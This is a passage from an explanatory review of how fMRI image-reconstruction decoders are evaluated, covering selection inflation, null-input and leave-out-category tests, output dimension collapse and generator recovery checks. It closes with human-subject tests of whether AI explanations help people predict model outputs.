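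At first they used the shuffled data only for the autoencoder features, which set the rough layout, and took the text features from the real recordings. Keeping the best of five pictures gave plausible matches. They then used shuffled data for both sets of features, so that no information about the photograph could reach the generator, and still found convincing matches.

Their explanation is that NSD's photographs cover a narrow range of subject matter and the translator's predictions stay close to it (a problem they call output dimension collapse), so a few attempts can produce the right kind of picture.

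The paper shows these results as example pictures, without scores. The examples prove that a convincing match can come from data with no information, but they don't show how often this happens or how much of the decoder's success with real recordings is due to selection. The first version of the experiment is less surprising than the second, because the real text features could still have steered the generator towards a surfer.

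### Keeping the best of several pictures

Some simple probability shows how much selection can do. If each picture has a probability $p$ of resembling the target by luck, and the attempts are independent, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one match is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose a decoder ignores the recording and picks at random from 40 equally common subjects, roughly the number of clusters in NSD. A single picture would have the right subject 2.5% of the time. If the decoder made five pictures for each photograph, at least one would have the right subject 11.9% of the time. Over 1,000 test photographs, about 119 would have at least one matching picture, which is far more than a figure needs.

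Selection can inflate identification accuracy even more. Suppose again that the recording contributes nothing and the pictures differ only through the generator's random noise. Researchers keep whichever of $N$ pictures is most similar to the target, then compare it with one distractor that they didn't select for its similarity to the target. Before selection, each of the $N+1$ pictures was equally likely to be the most similar to the target. Identification fails only if the distractor is the most similar, so it succeeds with probability $N/(N+1)$.

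| Pictures per recording | Chance of a match if $p$ = 2.5% | Chance of a match if $p$ = 20% | Identification accuracy with no brain information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 67.2% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The last column shows a worst case, in which researchers use the same similarity measure to select pictures and to score them. Using different measures for the two steps would reduce the inflation, and so would using a generator whose pictures from one recording all look alike.

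As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to fix the number of pictures per recording and the selection rule before the evaluation, to draw the published examples at random, and to report how much the results vary with the random seed, the number that determines the generator's noise. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto similarly generated five pictures and showed three of them, chosen at random.

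Selecting among candidate images is harmless if the selection doesn't use the target, as when MIRAGE chooses among 16 candidates. If the recording were pure noise, MIRAGE would be no more likely to choose an image of a surfer than one of a pizza.

### The null-input test

Shuffling every voxel separately has a drawback as a general test. Neighbouring voxels normally rise and fall together, and shuffling destroys this pattern, so the decoder gets data unlike any real recording. A low score might only mean that the decoder handles strange data badly. Activity from another trial avoids this, because it's a normal recording that happens to belong to a different picture. Zhang and colleagues build their test on such swaps. For the surfer, it would go like this:

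1. Run the trained decoder on the surfer recording, with the number of pictures, the random seeds and the selection rule fixed in advance. Score the result against the surfer photograph.
2. Replace the recording with one from a trial with any other picture, such as the doughnuts. Keep everything else the same, including the seeds, and score the new result against the surfer photograph again.
3. Do the same with a recording from a trial with a different picture of the same category, in this case another surfer.
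4. Repeat this for all the test pictures and many random pairings (Zhang and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 where feasible) to check that the correct pairing scores higher than luck would explain.

When researchers swap in the wrong recordings, they must select pictures by the same rule as before, such as keeping the one closest to the target. Pictures from the right and wrong recordings then benefit from the same selection, so comparing them shows what the right recording adds.

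The test can take very little extra work. If the decoder uses the same seeds for every recording and never uses the target, step 2 produces the doughnut reconstruction that the researchers already have, so they only need to score it against the wrong photograph.

Retraining the translator on recordings paired with the wrong photographs shows whether it can learn anything from the correct pairs, while swapping recordings shows whether the finished decoder uses the recording it gets.

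### Neural dependence

Zhang and colleagues call the drop in score the neural dependence, $\Lambda$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the average score over trials and random seeds, then

$$\Lambda = \mathcal{E}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{null}}.$$

They also define a normalised version, which divides the drop by the part of the real score that lies above chance:

$$\tilde\Lambda = \frac{\Lambda}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{chance}}}.$$

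They proposed both tests in November 2026 and have not validated them on independent data, so nobody yet knows how reliably the tests separate good decoders from bad ones.

In this invented example, the score is how often a reconstruction is closer to its target than to a photograph drawn from a large outside collection, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Recording | Score | Drop | Share of the above-chance score |
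|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0.80 | | |
| From any other picture | 0.60 | 0.20 | 67% |
| From another picture of the same category | 0.75 | 0.05 | 17% |

With the right recording, the decoder scores 0.30 above chance. Of this, 0.10 remains with an unrelated recording, perhaps because the decoder's pictures resemble the test photographs in general more than they resemble the outside collection. Another 0.15 comes from getting the category right. Only 0.05, or 17%, depends on which picture of that category the person saw. Someone who knew only the score of 0.80, or only the 67%, would think much better of this decoder than someone who also knew the 17%.

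A decoder that returned the same surfer for every recording would have a neural dependence of zero, however well it scored.

Whether an unrelated recording makes a useful test depends on the score. In standard pairwise identification, the distractors are the decoder's own reconstructions of other pictures. Swapping in an unrelated recording then means comparing one wrong reconstruction with another, which gives about 50% on average whatever the decoder does. The score always falls to chance, so the normalised value is always about 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out the same problem for decoders that output only a label. With such scores, only the same-category swap can be informative.

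The normalised value can also fall outside 0 to 100%. If the real score is 0.60 and the null score is 0.45, the drop is 0.15 and the above-chance score is 0.10, which gives 150%. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers should report such values as they are, because a null score below chance is a sign that the score itself is biased. When the real score is barely above chance, the normalised value is very unstable, and a difference of one percentage point can change it from 0 to 50%.

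Swapping recordings can't detect a decoder that relies on the cue. In NSD-Imagery, the cue letter stays on the screen while the participant imagines the surfer. A decoder trained on those imagery trials could learn to recognise the brain's response to the letter and produce the matching picture. Each swap would exchange the response to the letter along with the imagery, so the score would drop even if the decoder used only the letter. MIRAGE avoids this because its training data come from people looking at photographs without the letters. For decoders trained on imagery, Zhang and colleagues recommend a control that uses brain activity from the cue alone, or one that assigns the letters to different pictures.

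Even a clear drop in score with same-category recordings doesn't show that every detail in the image came from the brain recording. Suppose the decoder recovers the surfer's position but nothing else about him. The image will score better with the right recording than with one made while the person viewed a different surfer, but his face, his wetsuit and the shape of the wave may all be invented.

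Few researchers have published tests like these. Zhang and colleagues checked ten imagery studies and found only one that fully reported a suitable null test, an EEG study that classified imagined objects without producing pictures. Five others partially reported one. NSD-Imagery has only one surfer, but researchers could run the same-category test on its four bars by swapping recordings between bars at different angles.

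### How much of the recording a decoder needs

Swapping recordings shows whether a decoder uses the recording. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the recording a decoder needs by forcing all the brain data through a bottleneck, a short list of numbers between the voxels and the rest of the decoder.

For Brain Diffuser, the input was about 14,000 voxels. A first set of weights combined them into $L$ numbers, and a second set predicted the decoder's usual image and text features from those numbers. The researchers trained both sets together so that the $L$ numbers would keep the information most useful for predicting the features. They repeated this for different values of $L$ and scored the resulting pictures.

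They also set a lower limit (the random baseline) and an upper limit (the ceiling) for each score. For the baseline, they trained and ran the decoder on random numbers instead of brain data. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the photograph's true features, which is what a perfect translator would produce. The table shows Brain Diffuser's approximate limits and its performance with only 50 numbers, as a share of the full decoder's performance. DreamSim is a score designed to match human judgements of visual similarity.

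| Score | Random baseline | Ceiling | Performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

So Brain Diffuser could achieve most of its full performance with just 50 numbers, nearly 300 times fewer than it normally gets. Even those 50 were partly redundant, since about 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original recordings. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder showed a similar pattern.

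A decoder that has never received brain data gets a CLIP similarity of 0.48, so a paper that reports 0.60 without this baseline makes its decoder look far better than it is. For SSIM, the scores with no brain data and with perfect features differ by only 0.15.

Mayo and colleagues also found that even very short lists carried the picture's brightness, contrast and edge strength, but only longer lists carried the class of the largest object. Most of the weight fell on the outer parts of early visual cortex, and longer lists relied more heavily on these same areas instead of bringing in new ones.

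Each of the 50 numbers can combine all 14,000 voxels, so the result doesn't mean that 50 voxels are enough. Combining many noisy voxels is a sensible way to get a cleaner signal. Fifty precise numbers can also distinguish an enormous number of pictures, so using only 50 doesn't mean that very little information gets through.

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior supplies many of the details in these pictures, and that decoders should use more of the recording. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because such a short list of numbers can't specify every detail of a photograph. The second depends on how much usable information the recording contains. If fMRI captures only a few dozen reliable facts about a picture, even an ideal decoder would stop improving after a few dozen numbers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the decoder wastes information or the recording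 contains little to use. This matters especially for mental imagery, because Kneeland and colleagues cite evidence that brain activity varies in fewer ways when people imagine pictures than when they see them.

The method also takes more work than swapping recordings, because researchers have to build the bottleneck into each decoder and retrain the decoder for every bottleneck length. It works badly when the full decoder is already close to the random baseline, as Mayo and colleagues found with a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into text. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, that decoder kept between 20% and 50% of its already low performance, depending on the score.

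*MoRE-Brain* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a new decoder and two older ones, MindEye2 and MindBridge. The new decoder's SSIM, DreamSim and Inception scores depended more on the length of the list than the older decoders' scores did. The paper takes this as a sign that the new decoder makes good use of the fMRI signal, but a decoder that packs the same information less efficiently would also need a longer list. MindEye2's CLIP similarity score stayed high and almost flat at every length tested. Its random baseline, which used pictures made without brain data, already scored about 0.8, so this measure can hardly show whether the decoder is using the brain recording.

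### The reply from MIRAGE's developers

Kneeland and colleagues respond to Shirakawa's and Mayo's criticisms first by pointing to the distractors in their rating experiment. Raters chose between two pictures from the same decoder, so the diffusion model had shaped both equally. If the pictures had depended only on the diffusion model, raters could not have told which one belonged to the target and would have been right half the time. They did much better than that, for imagined pictures as well as seen ones.

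This argument is good because the distractor is exactly what the decoder produces from another trial's recording, which makes the experiment a null-input test with human judges. It rules out the possibility that MIRAGE ignores the recording. But a decoder that recovered only "surfing" would also pass, because the distractor never showed a different surfer. Zhang and colleagues therefore give MIRAGE only partial credit for its null test.

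Kneeland and colleagues' second argument uses the strength setting, which controls how much noise MIRAGE adds to its rough layout before the diffusion model removes the noise. At 0.4 the final picture stays close to the layout, and at 1.0 the noise erases the layout. They reason that if the prior were responsible for the results, raters should do better as the strength goes up.

They repeated the rating experiment at strengths from 0.4 to 1.0, with only the text features guiding the diffusion model. As the strength increased, accuracy fell significantly for seen pictures but didn't change significantly for imagined ones. They conclude that the pictures contain plenty of decoded signal even when the diffusion model does very little.

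The results at low strength support this, because they show that the rough layout carries information about the target without much help from the diffusion model. The fall for seen pictures supports it further, since it suggests that the layout held something the text features couldn't replace. But even with minimal diffusion, the image still depends on a prior, because the layout comes from an autoencoder trained on photographs. The autoencoder has 75 layers of features. MIRAGE predicts the first 31 from the recording, and the autoencoder fills in the other 44 by random sampling.

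The results at high strength fit the conclusion less well. At strength 1.0 the layout is gone, and the recording can influence the picture only through the text features. The diffusion model then determines where the surfer stands and what the wave looks like, except for anything the text features specify. Yet raters identified these pictures of imagined scenes about as often as the ones that kept their layout. The recognition rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a picture's details came from the brain.

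The prediction also doesn't address part of the criticism. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that the generator adds convincing details that the person never saw. These details don't necessarily make a picture easier to identify, especially when the distractor has just as many. A decoder could invent nearly everything except the picture's subject and still produce the flat line that Kneeland and colleagues found.

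Kneeland and colleagues add that MIRAGE does best on shapes and single words, which they describe as outside the diffusion model's prior. That description is reasonable for black bars on a grey background, but much less convincing for words such as "banana" and "zebra", since a model that draws pictures from text has surely learned what bananas look like. Even for the shapes, they concede that the reconstructions tend to have the right basic structure but "seemingly random semantic content" in the details. Those invented details are easy to identify because a plain bar has no details to recover.

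They also compared MIRAGE with two retrieval methods, which predict CLIP features from the recording and return the closest of 1,000 existing photographs. None of the fine detail in those photographs can have come from the brain. For imagined scenes, MIRAGE had a higher pixel correlation than the better retrieval method (0.181 against 0.153). But its EffNet distance was worse (0.888 against 0.756), and EffNet was the standard score that agreed best with raters in Park's study. Five of the six scenes come from the same set of 1,000 photographs, so the retrieval methods may sometimes have returned the target itself. Even so, an image can evidently score well when all its fine detail comes from an existing photograph.

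Researchers could compare the ten pictures that Kneeland and colleagues generated from each recording to find out which details came from the recording. If the surfer leans left in nine of the ten but his wetsuit is a different colour every time, the recording didn't determine the colour. The lean might come from the recording, or the generator might tend to draw surfers leaning left. Researchers could tell which by generating pictures from recordings of people imagining other surfers, some of them leaning right, and checking whether the lean in the pictures changes to match.

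## Testing new content and each stage of the decoder

A decoder can depend on the brain recording and still be unable to reconstruct content missing from its training data. NSD's training photographs include many surfers, so the translator only has to recognise the brain's response to surfing and predict features similar to those it was trained on. If someone imagined a category missing from those photographs, the decoder might produce a sharp picture of something else. Researchers can check for this by leaving a category out of training and testing the decoder on it. They can also test the translator and the generator separately to find out which one causes the error.

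### How similar the training and test pictures are

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped NSD's photographs so that pictures with similar CLIP text features were close together. They could describe each of the roughly 40 clusters with a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely matched a training photograph in layout as well as subject.

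The team then tested the translator on a much harder identification task than the usual pairwise one. For one participant, they compared the features predicted from each test recording with the true features of the right photograph and all 8,859 training photographs. A prediction counted as correct only if the right photograph was the closest match. Predicted CLIP features almost never identified the right photograph. Predicted features for the middle layers of VGG19, the object-recognition network that iCNN uses, did moderately well.

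The translator could have recovered each photograph's subject from the CLIP features and still scored near zero. If the 40 clusters were equal in size, each would contain about 221 training photographs. A translator that always found the right cluster but guessed within it would pick the right photograph about once in 222 attempts, or 0.45% of the time. The CLIP score is therefore consistent with features that carried the subject and little else, while the VGG19 features must have carried something more specific to the picture.

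### Leaving out a category

To test new kinds of content, Shirakawa's team removed one cluster of photographs at a time from the training data. For example, they trained the translator without the skiing cluster, then used it to predict features from recordings of people looking at skiing photographs. For comparison, they trained another translator on the same number of photographs without excluding that cluster.

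They checked which of the 40 clusters' average features each prediction was closest to. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, but accuracy often fell to 0% for the cluster left out of training because the predictions moved towards clusters in the training data. Pairwise identification still often stayed above chance. If surfing were left out, the translator might predict features like those of skiing. These would still be closer to the features of a surfer than to those of a pizza, so the decoder could get most pairwise comparisons right without ever producing a surfer.

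Removing a cluster can leave traces of its subject elsewhere in the training data, such as a small surfer in the background of a beach photograph. To avoid this, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, used labels that list the objects in each photograph. They removed every picture containing a broad category, such as animals, from one participant's training data and tested only on pictures containing it. They repeated this for 12 categories, four participants and three decoders, including Brain-IT, a newer decoder that trains on several people at once.

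The main score, object recall, is the share of objects from the missing category that a detection program also finds in the reconstruction. For example, a zebra in the photograph counts as recalled only if the program also finds a zebra in the reconstruction.

| Decoder | CLIP identification, category included | CLIP identification, category left out | Object recall, category included | Object recall, category left out | Object recall, left out but with simulated recordings |
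|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

MindEye2 lost more than three quarters of its object recall, although its CLIP identification score still looked respectable. Its training on other people's responses to the missing category helped little. Brain-IT kept 63% of its recall, so the size of the loss depends on the decoder.

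The last column shows an attempted remedy. Kim and colleagues used an encoding model to simulate the participant's brain responses to pictures of the missing category and added these to the training data. This recovered between 40% and 78% of the lost recall. The test recordings were the same real ones as before, so they must have contained information about the category that the decoders had not learned to use. A decoder could also raise its recall by putting animals in every picture, but that wouldn't easily explain why CLIP identification improved too.

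*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) reports better results for a decoder that produces text. The researchers trained three versions of CorText, a model that turns brain activity into language, leaving a different category out of the training data each time. The models' captions for the missing categories were close to human captions, and the models also did well at choosing the category. Both tests are easier than reconstructing an image of the right object, but they are evidence that some kinds of decoder can work on categories they weren't trained on.

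Researchers could run the same test on imagery by retraining MIRAGE without any photographs of surfers, then giving it the recordings of people imagining a surfer. A picture of a person standing on a wave would be much stronger evidence than the surfer it produces now.

### Why a translator can only mix what it has seen

The mathematics of ridge regression explains much of this failure. Let each row of $X$ be a training recording and each row of $Y$ the features of the picture shown. Leaving out the constant, the weights for all the features are

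$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a new recording $x$, the predicted features are

$$\hat y = W^\top x = Y^\top m = \sum_i m_i\,y_i, \qquad m = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}x.$$

Here $y_i$ is the list of features for training picture $i$, and $m_i$ is a single number. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training pictures' features. The new recording only sets the weights, which can be negative, so the decoder can't predict features that no such sum could produce. Including the constant doesn't remove this restriction, because the constant also comes from the training data. Shirakawa and colleagues called the restriction output dimension collapse and blamed it for the convincing pictures from shuffled activity.

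Suppose there are only two features, "outdoors" and "snow", and the training pictures form two tight clusters, with pizzas at (0, 0) and skiers at (1, 1). Any weighted sum of these points has two equal coordinates, such as (0.3, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.8). A surfer, who is outdoors without snow, should be at (1, 0), but the closest the translator can get is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between a pizza and a skier.

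A third cluster of pictures would help the translator predict the surfer's features, even if that cluster contained no surfers, but more pictures of pizzas and skiers would not. Suppose the researchers added snow globes on indoor tables, at (0, 1). Subtracting a snow globe's features from a skier's gives (1, 0), so the translator could predict the surfer's features by combining examples from its training data.

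Shirakawa's team simulated this with many more features, keeping the number of training examples at 500,000 and varying the number of clusters. The translator never identified a new cluster when there were few clusters, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as accurately as familiar ones. The number of clusters it needed to pass 50% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

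This is fairly encouraging, because the training pictures only need to vary in enough independent directions. Filling every region of the feature space would take exponentially many clusters. But the simulated brain responses were a linear function of the features plus noise, so the result doesn't establish how many kinds of photograph a real experiment would need.

### Too few pictures

Collapse can also occur without clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that predictions learned from $n$ training pictures can vary in at most $n$ independent directions. MIRAGE predicts 91,168 layout features but trains on at most 10,000 different pictures per person, so its layout predictions can vary in at most 10,000 directions. Its 768 CLIP image features are too few for this limit to affect them, although clustering still might.

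To measure the damage, the researchers calculate the best possible prediction, which is the weighted sum of training features closest to the true features. They can then split the squared error in two:

$$\|\hat y - y\|^2 = \|\hat y - \hat y^{\text{best}}\|^2 + \|\hat y^{\text{best}} - y\|^2.$$

In the surfer example, the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5). If the translator predicts (0.8, 0.8), the total squared error is 0.68. Collapse makes 0.50 of this (74%) unavoidable. Better weights would eliminate the other 0.18.

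Otsuka and colleagues did this calculation for Deeprecon, using iCNN's features with a ridge-type translator. The unavoidable part, which would remain even with a noise-free recording, was about 70% of the error for photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. A smaller error in the features doesn't always produce a better picture, but here the pictures made from the best possible features were blurred too.

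The best possible prediction depends only on the pictures, so researchers can calculate it before scanning anyone and choose more varied pictures if necessary. The limit also applies to imagery, because a ridge translator trained on viewed photographs can only return a mixture of those photographs' features, whatever the participant imagines.

### Predicting each feature from its own voxels

Ridge regression mixes whole training pictures because it uses the same voxels for every feature, which gives every feature the same weights $m_i$. A sparse translator selects a small set of voxels for each feature. The weights can then differ between features, so the predictions need not be mixtures of whole training pictures.

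Kamitani and colleagues describe an early success with this approach, Miyawaki's 2008 decoder. It reconstructed images made of black and white patches on a 10-by-10 grid, which allows $2^{100}$ possible images. The researchers trained small decoders for local parts of the grid, each using only the relevant voxels, and combined their predictions. After training on 440 random patterns, the decoder could reconstruct shapes and letters that were not in its training data.

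If a feature depends on only $s$ of $d$ voxels, an ideal method needs roughly $s\log(d/s)$ training examples. For 50 of 14,000 voxels, that is about 280, ignoring constant factors. But the method has to find the right voxels, since Otsuka and colleagues show that choosing them at random doesn't reduce the error. In the example with pizzas and skiers, a sparse translator couldn't tell which voxels are right, because "outdoors" and "snow" always occur together, so any voxel that correlates with one also correlates with the other. Sparse translators therefore still need varied training pictures.

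On real recordings, the benefit was small. The sparse translator had a slightly lower error than the ridge-type one on Deeprecon with VGG19 features, and no advantage with CLIP features. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, which they estimate at about five times the signal. CLIP also tends to spread information across many features, so each feature may depend on too many voxels for selection to help.

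### Testing the generator with the true features

Even a perfect translator would be of limited use if the generator couldn't turn the correct features back into the right picture. Shirakawa and colleagues test the generator with what they call a recovery check, which uses no brain data. They calculate a photograph's true features, give them to the generator and compare the result with the photograph.

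iCNN returned a close match. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder and Brain Diffuser, which both use text features, returned pictures with a similar meaning but a different appearance. For Brain Diffuser, the team also tested each set of features separately. The autoencoder features gave back something close to the original photograph, while the CLIP features gave a noticeably different picture. Much of the visual detail is therefore available at the layout stage, and the diffusion model can replace it when it redraws the picture.

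These comparisons rely on example pictures. Mayo's ceiling for Brain Diffuser, described in the previous section, came from the same kind of check and was a pixel correlation of about 0.70. So the final picture can keep much of the layout even if it looks different to a person.

The choice of generator also affects the check. Shirakawa's team could recover a reasonable copy of a picture from around the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers by adjusting the picture's pixels directly, and from the 15th by using a generator trained on photographs. Some of that improvement may come from the generator's training, so a check with a weaker prior about how images look is better evidence of what the features contain.

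A recovery check doesn't test whether the features can be predicted from brain activity, but if a decoder fails the check, better recordings alone won't fix it. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that pictures made from text features are visualisations of decoded meaning and shouldn't count as reconstructions.

When the target is imagined, researchers can do only part of this check. They can test whether the generator reproduces the memorised surfer photograph, because this requires no brain data. But they can't measure the translator's error on the picture in the participant's head, because they can't calculate that picture's true features. They can only measure how much the translator's output differs from the photograph's features.

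Researchers could make the generator's part of the check more relevant by using pictures that resemble what people may imagine, such as a blurred surfer, a surfer without a wave or a faint figure on a blank background. If the generator turns all of these into crisp beach photographs, it can't show a vague mental image even when the translator predicts the features perfectly.

### Choosing between a true and a slightly false description

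Researchers can also test the translator's output before a generator adds any detail. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From "What-If" to "What-Is"*, had a language model change one object, attribute or relation in each photograph's caption. "A red apple on a wooden table" might become "A green apple on a wooden table". They converted the captions into lists of numbers comparable with the features decoded from the brain. The decoder passed only if its features were closer to the true caption than to any altered one.

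MindEye2 passed the test for 62.3% of pictures, averaged over four participants. The same features picked the right photograph over an unrelated one 98.4% of the time. Guessing can't score above 50% on either test, so the features carried some detail, but far less than the 98.4% score suggests.

Yan's team also trained a new version of MindEye2, called ConceptAlign, to reject altered captions. It scored 63.7%, a small gain that varied between participants. When a different language model wrote two false captions per picture, ConceptAlign scored 35.2%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and did no better than versions trained without such captions. On 178 pictures whose false captions people had checked, it scored 78.1%. The score evidently depends heavily on the source of the captions and how they are written.

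A low score may also come from the text features. If the features for "a dog behind a man" and "a man behind a dog" are nearly the same, even perfect brain decoding can't tell the two scenes apart. Running the test with the photograph's own features would show how high a decoder could score, just as a recovery check does for the generator.

This test suits imagery well because, unlike the recovery check, it needs a description rather than a picture. With AVID, for example, researchers could compare the description of a blue diamond with one of a red diamond, using the same control for responses to speech as before.

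### Bars and crosses as a reply

Kneeland and colleagues say that results on NSD-Imagery's simple shapes soften these criticisms of decoders trained on NSD. The decoders they tested had trained only on NSD's photographs, which look nothing like black bars on a grey background. Yet raters identified the shapes well above chance for most of these decoders.

The diagonal-bar result rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that a decoder can only sort recordings into the 40 or so subjects it knows, because none of those subjects is a diagonal bar. But the reconstructions kept little more than the bar's angle and filled the rest with invented content. We would expect this from output dimension collapse if the training photographs varied enough in some features and not in others. Photographs contain edges at every angle, such as horizons, tree trunks and sloping roofs, so a mixture of their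 features can represent a tilted bar. They contain hardly any empty grey backgrounds, so a mixture is less likely to represent one.

Shirakawa's team had reported a worse result for shapes. They retrained Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder and Brain Diffuser on Deeprecon, after paying people to write the captions these decoders need. Both decoders turned simple shapes into realistic pictures that looked very different from the originals. But Deeprecon has only 1,200 training photographs, compared with nearly 9,000 in NSD, and training on too few pictures can itself cause collapse. The lack of overlap between training and test categories may explain only part of the failure. Dataset size can't explain all of it either, because iCNN reconstructed the shapes well from the same data.

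Kneeland's team also used an easier test than Shirakawa's. In Kneeland's forced choice, a tilted object of any kind could pass for a tilted bar, whereas Shirakawa's team asked whether the picture looked like the shape. A decoder can therefore pass the first test and fail the second with the same picture.

Kneeland and colleagues' own results support part of the criticism. Raters identified Brain Diffuser's reconstructions of imagined scenes more often than its reconstructions of shapes that participants were looking at. Imagining a picture gives a weaker signal than seeing one, so the scenes should have been harder to reconstruct. The researchers infer that a picture's similarity to the training photographs currently limits these decoders more than its complexity does, and they expect training on a wider range of pictures to help.

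## Testing explanations of AI models with people

Researchers can't check a reconstruction against the picture in a participant's head, but they can check a prediction about an AI model by running the model. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "surfer" and an attribution map highlights the foam around the surfboard. Researchers could ask people whether the map looks like a good explanation, but this would only collect opinions. They could also ask people to predict how the classifier will label the photograph with the foam painted out, then run the classifier on the edited photograph to see who was right.

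People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how well they will predict a model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students predict a model's outputs and rate explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed the reasons for an output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove there is no link, but even a 5.2-point increase would be a weak one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a similar result for language models that explain their own answers. People found the explanations very convincing, but the more convincing ones were no better for predicting what the model would do.

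### Four tasks with checkable answers

| Task | What the participant does | Right answer | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Studies explained examples, then predicts the model's output for a new input | The model's recorded output | The explanations tell people something general about the model |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output after a change to the input | The model's output for the changed input | The explanation tells people what this output depends on |
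| Forced choice for a unit | Sees images that strongly activate a unit, then picks which of two new images activates it more | The recorded activations | People can recognise what the unit responds to, for images like those in the test |
| Error detection | Sees an output with its explanation and judges whether the output is correct | The true label | The explanation helps people decide when to rely on the model |

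In the first three tasks, the right answer is the model's behaviour, which researchers can record without knowing anything about its reasoning. To score error detection, researchers also need the correct answer to the problem. People can detect errors well without learning how the model works.

People can succeed at any of the four tasks without using the explanation. For example, someone who knows what a surfer looks like can often predict a good classifier's label without reading it. An experiment's value therefore depends on what the researchers compare the explanation with.

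### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their 32 students gave 2,166 answers. The forward test had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
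3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The explained examples had to differ from the test inputs because some explanations reveal the answer. LIME, one of the methods, fits a weighted list of features to the model's behaviour around one input and prints the predicted output next to the list.

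The researchers also made sure the model was wrong on half of the test inputs. The review model was right 80.9% of the time, so on ordinary reviews a student could have scored about 81% by guessing the true label and ignoring the model. On these test inputs, a student using the same strategy would score 50%.

Explanations clearly helped in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points, from an average of 70.7% without explanations. A method that showed the most similar training example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points each way. Even if no method worked, about one of the paper's 20 such comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. In the forward test, some of the improvement may also have come from repetition, because students studied the examples twice and no group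 did this without explanations.

A useful explanation has to show what the model would do without the words it cites, as one failure illustrates. The model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and one method's explanation was that the single word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The students then had to predict the output for an altered review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had also changed. The model switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right.

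Language models can now explain their answers in fluent sentences, but these explanations may help people no more than earlier kinds did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

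Hong and Roth call the two-point gain in accuracy modest. With 700 answers in each phase, it amounts to 14 extra right answers, which could easily be luck. Confidence rose much more, which is concerning if accuracy barely changes. Some participants changed a right prediction to a wrong one. One of them read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, but the comparison didn't determine the model's answer.

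### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Feature visualisations are synthetic images made to activate a unit strongly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared feature visualisations with a much simpler explanation, the photographs that activate the unit most. Participants saw one kind of image or the other, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit.

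Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than laypeople. Carefully chosen visualisations, like those that papers tend to print, weren't significantly more helpful than randomly chosen ones.

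Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that photographs contain misleading coincidences. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't show which of the two a unit responds to, but a synthetic image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by making two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place. Participants had to say which version would still activate the unit strongly.

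Synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did, with accuracy of about 67% for both. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because they guessed that covering a dog matters more than covering the sky. Comparing the 67% with the 50% expected from guessing would therefore suggest that the images added 17 points, when they added about seven.

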